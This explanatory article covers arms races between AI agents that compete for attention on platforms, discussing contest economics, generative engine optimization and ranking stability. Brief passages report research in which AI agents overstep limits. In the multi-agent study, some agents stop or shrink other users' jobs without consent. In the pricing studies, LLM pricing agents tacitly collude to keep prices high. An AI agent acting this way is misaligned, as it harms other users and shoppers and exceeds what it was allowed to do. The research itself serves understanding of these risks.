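# Arms races between AI agents competing for attention on a shared platform

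## What is an attention market, and how do AI agents compete in it?

In an attention market, many parties use content, bids or prices to compete for one audience's limited time and attention. Search engines, shopping sites, social feeds and chatbots that answer questions from web pages all create such markets. For most of these markets' history, the competing people and firms decided for themselves what to write, bid and charge. They now hand more and more of these decisions to agents, which are programs that choose actions for an owner and adjust them based on the results.

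The idea that attention is an economic resource goes back to Herbert Simon. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon compared information to rabbits. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce and has to be allocated among them. Information likewise uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon also argued that recipients bear most of the cost of information, since the cost of a newspaper includes the time spent reading it. Producers who don't bear that cost have little reason to limit how much of the reader's time they take up.

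Attention is both scarce and rivalrous, because a shopper reading one listing is not reading another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) builds this rivalry into its definition of a competitive environment, where the total reward has a ceiling and one agent's gain comes at the expense of others. In one of the paper's simulations, AI marketing agents post about products, 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer, and each agent's reward is its vote count. In real markets the total is not quite fixed, because a lower price or a clearer page can draw in people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

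### The three parties and one product search

The competing agents act for sellers, publishers or advertisers. The platform decides what the audience sees through a ranking, a feed, an auction or a generated answer, and usually earns money from the result. The audience reads, clicks and buys, and the platform and the agents receive data on these reactions, known as engagement. Each agent therefore adjusts to the platform's rule and to its rivals at the same time. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, every agent sees the most popular posts of the previous round, so agents can copy a style that wins votes one round later.

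Agents adjust different things on different platforms. On a social feed, they mostly adjust their content to increase engagement. On a search engine, they edit documents to rank higher or, where the engine writes its own answer, to be cited in it. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), a trade journalist's primer on generative engine optimization, reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved. In shops and advertising auctions, agents also adjust bids and prices.

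A shopping site combines all of these. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who types "humidifiers for bedroom" into Amazon and gets a page of 60 products. Some of the most prominent places are labelled "Sponsored", and Amazon fills these by auction. Each seller bids an amount per click for that search phrase and pays only if someone clicks. Amazon ranks the advertisements by both bid and relevance. It fills the remaining, "organic" places based on factors such as past sales, customer ratings and how often earlier visitors bought the product. Every listing shows a price, and Amazon takes a commission on each sale, typically 15%.

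Position matters because few shoppers read to the end of the page. Zhao and Berman cite a measurement in which the median shopper considered 15 products, and fewer than a quarter of shoppers considered a product in the middle of the page. A humidifier seller can respond by rewriting its title and description, which may increase sales and so improve its organic rank. It can also bid more for the sponsored slot or cut its price. These choices interact, since a seller that pays more per click has to recover the cost, most obviously by raising its price. Rivals can see prices but not bids, so their software can react to a price change within minutes.

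Suppose the shopper now sends an AI assistant to read the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock store, where three language models from that year chose among eight products arranged in two rows of four. All three chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they favoured. A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chances of being chosen when its position stayed the same. An assistant can read all eight listings at once, unlike a hurried human, but it still buys only one humidifier.

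### Best response, equilibrium, tacit collusion

Game theory has a few terms for situations like this, and an invented example illustrates most of them. Two sellers offer nearly identical humidifiers that cost them $20 each. Every day, 100 shoppers buy one humidifier each. Each seller charges either $50 or $40. If their prices match, they split the shoppers evenly; otherwise, the cheaper seller gets 80 of the 100. Their daily profits are as follows, with seller A's first.

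| | B charges $50 | B charges $40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $50** | $1,500 / $1,500 | $600 / $1,600 |
| **A charges $40** | $1,600 / $600 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

A competitor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. If B charges $50, A's best response is to charge $40, which earns it $1,600 instead of $1,500. If B charges $40, A's best response is still $40. The same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both to charge $40. Both would earn more if they both charged $50, but in a single day's trading each could then gain $100 by undercutting the other.

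The sellers meet again tomorrow, however. If A undercuts today, it gains $100. If B responds by charging $40 from tomorrow, A's earnings fall from $1,500 a day to $1,000, so A loses five times its gain in a single day of retaliation. Both may therefore stay at $50 indefinitely. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors sustain prices or bids that favour them over the other side of the market without any agreement or message. The $50 price is supracompetitive, meaning that it is above the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the shoppers pay the extra $10.

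A program can arrive at either price without ever seeing the table. Q-learning, the algorithm that economists have studied most in this connection, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. Say that its estimate for charging $40 is $1,000, and today it charges $40 and earns $1,600. With a learning rate of 0.15, the figure Zhao and Berman use, the new estimate is 0.85 × 1,000 + 0.15 × 1,600, or $1,090. That simplified version looks only at today's profit. The full rule also counts what the action leads to:

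Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state (yesterday's prices, for instance), a the action, π the profit it brings, α the learning rate, s′ the state that follows and a′ any action available there. The number δ, slightly below one, sets how much future profits count. The last term makes the estimate account for retaliation. If charging $40 today tends to lead the rival to charge a low price tomorrow too, the lower expected future profits reduce the estimate for $40.

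Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only when its environment is stable. Two Q-learners in one market keep changing each other's environment, so there is no proof that they will settle, though they always did in Zhao and Berman's simulations. When every simulated shopper compared all the products, two sellers whose goods cost 1 to make settled on a price of 1.7, above the Nash price of about 1.47.

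### What makes it an arms race

This time the same two sellers both charge $50, and each decides whether to spend $300 a day on polishing its listing. If only A spends the money, 20 shoppers switch from B to A. A then earns $1,800 after the expense, and B's earnings fall to $900. B's best response is to spend $300 too, which returns the split to fifty-fifty and leaves each with $1,200. Together they now spend $600 a day to sell the same amount as before.

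That is an arms race in the sense used here, because each side's effort raises the effort the others need to keep their place. Economists analyse the pure case as a contest, in which competitors spend effort for a share of a fixed prize and the effort is lost whoever wins. In practice, some of the effort can still be useful. For example, a rewritten description that adds the size of the water tank helps the shopper whoever makes the sale, but edits that only exploit a quirk of the ranking function help nobody once all the competitors have made them.

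Such competition can go wrong in two opposite ways. In wasteful escalation, the competitors all spend more but barely change their relative standing. In tacit collusion, they all hold back, at the expense of someone on the other side of the market. In both cases, the competitors would profit more from restraint than from rivalry. Which outcome occurs depends on whether their agents treat each round in isolation or adjust to the retaliation that follows.

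Restraint among competitors can help or harm everyone else, depending on what they restrain. A price war cuts sellers' profits but lowers prices for shoppers, so an understanding that ends it harms shoppers. An agreement to stop gaming the ranking would save sellers money and spare the audience some badly written content. Restraint in advertising bids is harder to judge, because the money sellers overspend goes to the platform rather than being wasted. In simulations, Zhao and Berman find that when many shoppers look only at the top listing, algorithms that settle on low bids can lead to lower prices for shoppers, because sellers have less advertising to pay for. "Collusion" in this literature describes how competitors behave, and showing who is harmed requires separate evidence.

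### What language models change

Much of the simulation work on these questions used simple learners, and simple learners are slow. In Zhao and Berman's set-up each Q-learner chooses among 15 prices and 10 bids in any of 2,250 possible states, which makes a table of 337,500 numbers to fill in by trial and error. They treat a run as settled only after both strategies have stayed the same for 100,000 periods. A seller that changed its price every hour would need more than eleven years for that final stretch alone. (A firm could train the program in a simulated market first, but then it needs a good simulation.)

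Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, give this long and costly training as a main reason to doubt that Q-learning would cause trouble in real markets. They used language models instead. Their GPT-4 pricing agents played 300 periods, which is less than two weeks at one price an hour. Over the last 50 periods, the agents' prices were above the Nash level. Repeating the experiment with GPT-5.2 gave the same result.

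The speed comes from what the model already knows. In each period it receives recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period, then writes out its reasoning, new notes and a price. Some of the notes advise against deep price cuts because they might start a price war, although price wars were not mentioned in the instructions. A Q-learner has to encounter retaliation many times before its estimates reflect it, whereas a language model can work out the danger from text, as a reader of the humidifier example can. A model's written reasoning does not always determine what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested the effect of such warnings by planting them in other agents' notes, and those agents set higher prices.

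Language models also make content easy to produce and revise. Allouah and colleagues gave a model a screenshot of their mock store, a product's list of features and the market shares of all the competitors, and asked it to improve the product's description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share by a statistically significant amount in a quarter of their tests. Only one seller at a time had this help, though, and the arithmetic of the $300 polish suggests that the gain would shrink if all eight sellers had it.

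Ye and Steinhardt point out that language models do not reliably behave like the rational maximisers that game theory assumes, and that training and prompts can change their behaviour in unexpected ways. A Nash equilibrium is therefore more useful as a baseline for comparing what such agents do than as a prediction of it.

### Agents already at work

Agents or similar systems already do each of these jobs, with varying human supervision. For content, MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio in which marketers generate several versions of one video advertisement, with different lengths, captions or end scenes. Meta's wider plan is for advertisers to supply context and guidance while its system does the rest, according to Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026).

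The software firm Writesonic runs agents to improve visibility in both traditional and AI search. According to Baker (2026) in *SEO Study*, the firm's founder told an industry audience that AI search's share of its sales leads had risen from 2.5% a year earlier to 35% by March. The firm sells tools of this kind, and AI search was growing anyway, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the agents contributed.

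Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta named a future that never came* that Amazon introduced Ads Agent, which helps advertisers with bids, in November 2025 and relaunched it on 29 September 2026 as the main interface to its advertising business. The conversational version, which Amazon Ads describes as a closed beta, recommends keywords, bids and budgets for sponsored listings, and the advertiser approves the changes before they take effect. Amazon also runs the auction in which those bids compete.

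## Why can every agent work harder and none gain attention?

In the earlier example, each humidifier seller could spend either $300 a day on its listing or nothing. Real agents can choose any amount and keep raising it as their rivals do. To work out where the spending stops, economists use a model called the Tullock contest. Gordon Tullock developed it to study rent-seeking, in which firms spend money to win favours such as a monopoly. Others have applied it to advertising, research races and online content.

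### How much competing agents spend

Suppose that an audience's attention is worth V dollars a day in total, that n agents compete for it, and that a post costs c dollars to make. Each agent's share of the attention equals its share of the posts. If agent i makes xᵢ posts and all the agents together make X, then agent i's daily profit is

V · xᵢ / X − c · xᵢ

One more post brings agent i extra attention worth about V · (X − xᵢ) / X². The agent gains by adding posts as long as this is more than c, so its best response is to stop where the two are equal. The agents are identical, so in equilibrium they all make the same number of posts, x, and X is n · x. Putting that into the condition gives V · (n − 1) / (n² · x) = c, and therefore

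x = V · (n − 1) / (c · n²)

*The theory of contests*, a 2007 survey by Corchón, derives a general version of this formula and proves that the contest has no other Nash equilibrium. Multiplying x by the cost of a post, c, and by the number of agents, n, gives their total spending, V · (n − 1) / n. This total doesn't depend on c, so if c falls, the agents make proportionally more posts and spend the same amount.

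If V = $100 and c = $1, two agents make 25 posts each, spend $50 between them and keep $25 each. Ten agents make nine posts each, spend $90 between them and keep $1 each. Each of the ten agents gets a tenth of the attention, the same share it would have got if each had made only one post.

The two agents can't easily agree to post less. If both kept a promise to make only five posts a day, each would earn $45 instead of $25. But if only one kept it, the other could make 17 posts, take 77% of the attention and earn about $60.

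### What happens when posts get cheaper

Now suppose a language model cuts the cost of a post to 10 cents. If only one of the two agents uses it, that agent makes about 83 posts a day, and its rival does best by cutting back to about eight. Each spends a little over $8, but the agent using the model gets 91% of the attention. Its profit rises from $25 to about $83, and its rival's falls to about 80 cents.

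The rival's obvious response is to adopt the tool too. Each agent then makes 250 posts a day, spends $25 and earns $25, as before. The audience faces 500 posts a day instead of 50, and the average post gets a tenth of the attention it used to.

An agent is better off with the tool whatever its rival does. It earns $83 instead of $25 if the rival lacks the tool, and $25 instead of 80 cents if the rival has it. If the tool costs $10 a day to rent, both agents still adopt it, and each ends up with $15 instead of the $25 it would earn if neither had the tool. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

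With more competitors, the first adopter gains far more, and loses it sooner. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for agents with unequal costs or skills, and applying it to the group of ten gives these daily figures:

| Agents using the cheap tool | Profit of each user | Profit of each other agent | Posts by all agents | Spending by all agents |
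|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $1.00 | 90 | $90 |
| 1 | $81.20 | $0.01 | 99 | $19 |
| 2 | $25.00 | $0 | 500 | $50 |
| 5 | $4.00 | $0 | 800 | $80 |
| 10 | $1.00 | – | 900 | $90 |

When only one agent has the tool, total spending drops, because that agent can outcompete the others without spending much. Once two agents have it, the other eight stop posting, because a $1 post competing with 500 cheap ones brings in only about 20 cents. Total spending climbs back to $90 as the others adopt the tool. A seller who saw only the first adopter's results would conclude that the tool is worth $80 a day.

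### When the effort is not wasted

The main assumptions behind these results are that the prize is fixed, the agents are equally skilled, and their effort is worth nothing to the audience. As the table shows, when one agent is much more efficient than its rivals, it takes most of the attention and the group wastes less.

Agents stop sooner, and so waste less, if each additional post costs more to make than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the wasted share as (1/γ) · (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of agents and the cost of effort grows as effort to the power γ. If doubling the output quadruples the cost (γ = 2), ten agents waste $45 of the $100, compared with $90 if it only doubles the cost (γ = 1). Language models may increase the waste, since the hundredth variation of an advertisement takes them no more work than the first.

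Timing can make the waste worse. In the basic contest, all agents choose their effort at the same time, but agents on a feed can see what their rivals have already posted. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), when competitors move in turn and observe earlier efforts, the efforts of just a few use up almost the whole prize. The calculation also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, which does not always happen when they compete for rank.

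Effort can also enlarge the prize, as when livelier posts draw people to the platform. Corchón models this by adding an amount a to the prize for each unit of effort. With a constant cost c per unit, each of n agents makes an effort of V₀ · (n − 1) / (n² · (c − a)), where V₀ is the prize before any effort and a is smaller than c. Suppose each $1 post attracts new attention worth 50 cents. Two agents then make 50 posts each instead of 25, and the prize grows from $100 to $150. The platform gains a larger audience, but the agents' total spending also rises by $50, so each still earns $25.

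If the effort improves the content, the audience's benefit has to be weighed against the cost. Suppose each post is worth 40 cents to readers. The original 50 posts cost $50 and give readers $20 of value. With the cheap tool, $50 produces 500 posts, which could give readers $200 of value. Cheap content would then be a clear improvement if readers can find and use ten times as many posts. If they have to skip most of them, and each skip takes 5 cents' worth of time, the larger volume costs them up to $25 a day. Simon said producers have little reason to limit this cost, and a charge for each message would give them one.

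A platform can influence which kind of effort brings exposure. In the simulations in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), creators made more substantive rewrites when a search system rewarded facts supported by sources, and the system gave better answers. The creators' exposure stayed about the same, so the audience benefited but the creators as a group did not.

### Human creators against generative AI

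*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Tullock contest to creators who differ in skill. Each human chooses how much content to make, counting both quantity and quality, at a cost that rises faster than output. Total attention grows with human content but gradually levels off. AI content costs nothing, and its strength depends on how much human content it has to learn from.

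In one version, the AI is a separate competitor, while in the other, any creator can switch to using it. When creators compete on a single topic, there is an equilibrium in which the least efficient creators switch and the most efficient continue to work by hand. The share that switches grows with the AI's capability and the number of creators, and shrinks when more attention is available. If the number of creators grows much faster than the attention, almost everyone switches.

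Yao and colleagues also simulated the contest. As the AI improved, the total output and payoff of human creators fell, but the average for those who remained rose because the AI had driven out their less efficient rivals. In simulations with several topics, strong AI also pushed human creators from popular subjects towards niche ones, where the AI had less material to learn from.

The paper's description of this outcome as a possible symbiosis is generous, because human creators as a group earn less. The result also depends on the assumptions. In the later contest model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), no creator strictly prefers manual work to generative AI in equilibrium, so there is no thriving minority of skilled humans.

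Yao and colleagues' model also differs from the basic contest in that creators who switch to AI do not choose how much to produce. The total amount of human work fixes their output, so they cannot race each other by producing more, as the two agents in that contest did. In one example with two creators and several topics, this dependence on human work leads to an endless cycle. When one creator adopts AI, the other works less, which leaves the AI with poorer material. The first creator then goes back to working by hand, and the second adopts AI instead.

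### What happens when rivals optimise too

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of editing pages so that AI search systems cite or use them more. It allows a more direct test because researchers can edit one page, then its rivals, and measure how the first page's gain changes.

Most early GEO experiments edited only one page. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) traces the often repeated promise of "up to 40%" more visibility to one such test. The researchers gave a language model five Google results for each query and edited one of them. Each page's score was its share of the words in the model's answer, with earlier words counting more. Adding quotations raised the edited page's score from 19.3 to 27.2. The five scores always added up to 100, so the other four pages lost whatever the edited page gained. The effect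 also depended on a page's starting position. With a technique that added references, the page in fifth place gained 115.1% and the page in first place lost 30.3%.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the adoption rate, the fraction of competitors that use a technique. It uses about 1,900 queries in six areas, from retail products to news, to test whether an edit makes the language model cite a page earlier in its answer. When only one page used a technique, it usually made no reliable difference, and only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area gave a statistically significant improvement. The best of these, a short summary at the top of a retail product page, moved the page up by about a third of a place on average. Putting the same kind of page first in the material given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places.

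Puerto and colleagues then had between one and ten competitors use the two most successful techniques, in retail and video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more joined in, approaching zero when all ten had adopted. That final result is largely arithmetic, because pages cannot all move up the same list. The steady decline is more informative, because it means an early adopter's results overstate what later ones can expect. The experiment used small models from 2024. It also did not measure the effort of editing, so it tests how competitors divide attention but not how much effort they put into competing for it.

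Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer techniques in *Beyond the Vacuum*. For each of 1,000 test queries, the engine received five pages, one of which was the target. The researchers edited between zero and four of the target's rivals, which they describe as adoption rates from 0% to 80%. The edits used a mixture of methods: random combinations of 15 techniques, added quotations, and an existing automated system. The visibility score again measured each page's share of the answer, so an equal split would give every page 20.

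An unedited target scored 20.03 when its rivals were also unedited. Its average score across all five adoption rates was 17.99. That average includes the rounds with no edited rivals, so its average in the other rounds must have been about 17.5. On a second engine, the drop was smaller, from 20.18 to 19.16. Doing nothing therefore left the target worse off as its rivals optimised, and the same was true of the agent left without the tool.

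Editing the target page helped less as more of its rivals were optimised. Adding statistics gave it a score of 23.08 against unedited rivals, but an average of 21.65 across all adoption rates. Once all four rivals had been optimised, pages that used a single technique scored slightly below the 20 or so they would have had if nobody had edited anything, though they would have scored even lower without their own edits.

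The researchers' own method did much better. They trained a small language model to read all five pages and choose a combination of techniques that suited the competition. Its score started at 32.62 and fell by only 11.4%, to about 29, as the rivals optimised, but none of those rivals had the same tool. If all five pages used it, their scores would still have to average about 20, so the result shows the value of being ahead but gives no reason to expect the lead to last. Readers also got less faithful answers, according to an automated judge that rated their faithfulness at 4.90, compared with 8.29 without rewriting. The researchers reply that such a measure cannot distinguish invented material from useful additions.

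The two experiments give different results for how well the techniques work, mainly because they measure different things. A page can take up more of an answer without being cited earlier. Their results agree on the effect of competition, and Martinez argues that this effect undermines any test of a single optimiser. The usual estimate of a treatment's effect assumes that treating one subject leaves the others unchanged. In GEO, editing one page changes the results of every other page, so the measured gain cannot predict what will happen once the technique is common.

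Martinez therefore recommends that experiments treat 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages and report the effects on untreated pages too. The survey gives only moderate confidence to the claim that competition erodes gains, because few studies cover the real web. In both experiments above, the rivals' edits were also fixed in advance, so no competitor could respond to what the target had done. Such responses are what make effort grow in an arms race.

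### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

The contest has a simple solution if one agent acts for all ten sellers. It could make one post for each of them, spend $10 in total and leave them with $90 to share, instead of the $10 they keep when they compete. (The same agent could also set all their prices, which their customers would like less.)

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used recent language models to compare these two arrangements in 77 scenarios. Either a single coordinator served all the users or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could exchange messages in only some of the runs. The agents shared resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, so the study is about scarcity in general rather than attention.

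In one environment, between four and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a budget too small to run every job. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, separate agents that could talk to each other scored 30%, and those that couldn't scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%. In another environment, where agents arranged group orders and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

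This supports the general point that agents serving their own users can leave the whole group worse off. But too many agents often held back, whereas in a Tullock contest they would all have worked too hard. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more combative, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so aggression towards other users did not always harm the group.

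Poor communication also explains part of the gap. In the group orders and trips, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the final order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it had reached that agent's working context before the order in only 47% to 67% of completed runs, depending on the model. Agents have trouble working together even when they share a goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs on a shared task. Some of what Paliskara and colleagues measured is therefore poor coordination, which better models or tools could reduce without changing anyone's incentives.

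Their remedies support the same conclusion. When they blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. Competing sellers are harder to help this way, because they can read each other's posts and still have a reason to post more.

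## Does competition for rank ever settle down?

In the Tullock contest, slightly more posts bring slightly more attention, so the agents can settle at one level of effort. In a search ranking, a tiny edit can move nearly all the exposure from one publisher to another, because the page in first place gets most of the clicks even when another page is almost equally relevant to the query. Whether this competition settles depends on how the platform divides exposure and on what publishers give up by changing their pages.

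### The publishers' game

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, model each document as a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings, which is also how many modern search engines represent text. The query is a point in the same space. Each publisher starts with the document it would prefer to publish and can move it towards the query to rank higher. Moving has a cost, because the page then conveys less of what the publisher wanted to say. A shop that specialises in air purifiers could rewrite its page to match searches for "quiet humidifier", for instance, but the page would then sell fewer purifiers. Each publisher's payoff is

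exposure − k · (distance moved)²

Exposure is the publisher's share of the audience, from 0 to 1, and k sets the cost of drifting from the original text.

Suppose the platform gives all the exposure to the document closest to the query and splits it equally if there is a tie. This follows the probability ranking principle, which is to list documents in order of how likely they are to be relevant. Stephen Robertson set out the principle in 1977, and it underlies most search methods. No other order serves users better for any fixed set of documents, but publishers respond to the order by editing their documents.

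For example, if two publishers, A and B, both start at a distance of 1 from the query, each gets half the exposure and earns 0.5. If k is 0.4 and A moves slightly towards the query, A takes all the exposure and earns almost 1. B can then overtake A by moving slightly further, and they keep overtaking each other until both reach the query. Each then gets half the exposure but loses 0.4 to the drift penalty, which leaves 0.1. Neither can do better alone, because a publisher that backs away from the query loses all its exposure and can earn at most zero. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The publishers earn a fifth of what they earned at the start, but users now have two documents that match their query exactly.

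If k is 0.8, a tie at the query leaves each publisher with a loss of 0.3, so one of them withdraws. Here is one possible sequence, in which the publishers choose positions 0.2 apart:

| Event | A has moved | B has moved | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A edges ahead | 0.2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B overtakes | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| A overtakes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
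| B overtakes | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.49 |
| A reaches the query | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.51 |
| B withdraws | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A relaxes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |

After A relaxes, both publishers are back where they were when A first edged ahead, so B overtakes A again and the climb restarts. Every move raises the mover's payoff, but the sequence never ends. Bidding for advertising slots can produce similar cycles.

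Madmon and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium when k is above one half, the point beyond which half the exposure no longer justifies moving a document to the query. They do not consider equilibria in which publishers choose their documents at random. Such an equilibrium may exist, but the documents would keep changing and the platform could not predict what its users would find.

### Why an earlier model always settled

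Five years earlier, *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It proved that under the probability ranking principle, any sequence of profitable moves leads to an equilibrium. In its model, each author picks one topic from a finite list. An author's quality on each topic is fixed, authors can switch topics without penalty, and the best document on a topic gets all of that topic's readers.

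In one example, two authors choose among three topics, which attract 50%, 30% and 20% of readers. If both write about the second topic, on which they are equally good, they get 15% each. One author is far better than the other on the most popular topic, so it switches and gets 50%. The other now has the second topic's 30% to itself. It would lose to its rival on the most popular topic and get only 20% on the last one, so it stays where it is and the competition ends after one move.

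The proof starts from the assumption that an endless cycle exists. An author who alone has the best document on the most popular topic has the largest possible audience and would never leave. The quality of the top document on that topic therefore cannot fall. It cannot rise either, because everything in a cycle eventually returns to where it began. The same argument then applies to the next most popular topic, and so on.

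The two results are compatible because they allow publishers to do different things. In the model with topics, an author cannot become slightly better than a rival on the same topic, so rivals don't keep overtaking each other, and holding first place never becomes too costly. In the publishers' game, small improvements are always available until someone reaches the query, and each one adds to the cost. Even there, the two publishers settle when k is 0.4. Ranking by relevance can therefore be stable, but it becomes unstable when publishers can keep making small, costly improvements and a share of first place is not worth the cost of reaching it.

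Madmon and colleagues also simulated the game with two publishers, running it 500 times for each of a range of drift costs up to k = 1, with random queries and starting documents. Under the probability ranking principle, most runs never settled. In a minority, the publisher that started further from the query could not overtake its rival in a single step, so neither publisher moved. Nearly all the others fell into the cycle of climbing, withdrawing and restarting.

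These simulations make equilibria look rarer than they are. With two publishers and k no higher than 0.5, the payoff formula implies that a tie at the query is always an equilibrium, yet the publishers cycle in the run that Madmon and colleagues chose as typical, where k = 0.5. The simulated publishers could move only in certain directions and by certain distances, so they usually could not land exactly on the query. Real writers cannot place a page exactly either, so cycles may also occur on the web, but the simulations are a poor guide to how often.

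### Ranking rules that make publishers stop

If abrupt changes in exposure cause the cycles, a platform could divide exposure more smoothly. The softmax rule, for example, gives each document a weight of e^(−β · distance), where distance is measured from the query, and exposure in proportion to that weight. A larger β shifts more exposure to the closest documents. With one rival at distance 1, a document that matches the query exactly gets 73% of the exposure if β is 1 and over 99% if β is 5.

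In the simulations, publishers under the softmax rule settled in every run, for every β tested. When β was 5 or 10, users also got more relevant results in the long run than under the probability ranking principle, because publishers no longer kept moving away from the query. However, settling is not guaranteed in general. Madmon and colleagues construct a game with β = 5 in which the two publishers make four small edits, each profitable for the publisher making it, and end up where they started.

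A guarantee is available for what economists call a potential game. In such a game, one function, φ, tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever publisher i changes its document, the change in its own payoff, uᵢ, equals the change in φ:

φ(after) − φ(before) = uᵢ(after) − uᵢ(before)

The publishers act as if they were all on the same hill and moved only uphill. They cannot return to an earlier point, and if they ignore gains below some small threshold, they must eventually stop. The cycle in the table shows that the game with k = 0.8 has no potential function. A potential is sufficient for settling but not necessary, since the model with topics always settles without a potential of this exact kind.

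Madmon and colleagues found a ranking rule that always produces a potential game. With n publishers, it gives publisher i an exposure of

1/n + a · (rivals' average distance from the query − i's own distance)

The slope a can be at most 1/n, because a larger slope could make some shares negative. Under this linear rule, the exposure a publisher gains by moving closer does not depend on where its rivals are. With squared distances, as in the example, each publisher has one best document whatever the others do, so none has a reason to leapfrog. If a is 1/2, A and B each move 1/(1 + 2k) of the way to the query and stop, which is 56% of the way when k is 0.4 and 38% when k is 0.8. Each earns about 0.38 in both cases.

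This stability makes the results less relevant to users. Madmon and colleagues measure a document's relevance as one minus its squared distance from the query. When k is 0.4, the linear rule lowers the relevance of the top document from 1 to 0.80. When k is 0.8, the relevance is 0.62, whereas over one full cycle in the table it averages 0.80. The publishers do better under the linear rule, since each earns only 0.21 on average during the cycle. The rule also favors the best document less as the number of publishers grows. With ten publishers, the best document can never get more than 20% of the exposure, even if the other nine are useless. Madmon and colleagues therefore suggest the rule for niche subjects with few publishers.

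All these results assume that publishers change their documents one at a time, and only when doing so increases their payoff. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, instead consider publishers that learn from hindsight. A publisher's regret is the extra payoff it would have received by keeping the single best document throughout, if its rivals had made the same moves. A publisher is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They justify this measure by arguing that clients judge search consultants in much the same way, by asking how much more they could have achieved had they known what competitors would do.

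The ranking rules in this analysis give each document a weight that falls with its distance from the query, and divide exposure in proportion to those weights. The convergence theorem applies when the weight falls at a constant or increasing rate as distance grows. In that case, each publisher's average document approaches its place in a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the softmax weight, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Even where the theorem applies, a publisher's current document can keep changing while its average settles.

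### Generative engines and the moving target

On an ordinary search engine, publishers edit their pages to match a fixed query. On a generative engine, they try to match an answer written from their own pages, so each edit can change that answer. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) extends the publishers' game to this case. The engine picks the documents closest to the question, averages them, and blends the average with its existing knowledge. Publishers gain exposure by being close to this answer and, as before, are penalized for moving away from their original text.

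Three publishers can chase such a target forever. Suppose their documents are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line, the answer is the average of all three, and the closest document gets all the exposure. The publisher at 0.5 moves to 0.65, halfway between its rivals. The average is now also 0.65, so that publisher gets all the exposure. The publisher at 0.6 then moves to 0.675, halfway between the other two, and takes all the exposure for the same reason. The documents become almost identical, but each edit still moves all the exposure to the publisher that made it. If every publisher's original text is at 0.5 and k is 1, each move raises the mover's payoff by more than 0.75.

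Other games have no resting point. For example, suppose five publishers with k = 1 start on a line of length 1, one at one end and four at the other. If they all moved to the same point, each would get a fifth of the exposure. But that point would be at least half the line away from some publisher's original text. That publisher would face a penalty of at least 0.25, so it would do better by returning to its original text. Dekel and colleagues prove that in every other arrangement, too, some publisher could do better by moving.

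As in ordinary search, the softmax rule does not give a potential game, and if β is high enough, agents in some games can keep making profitable edits forever.

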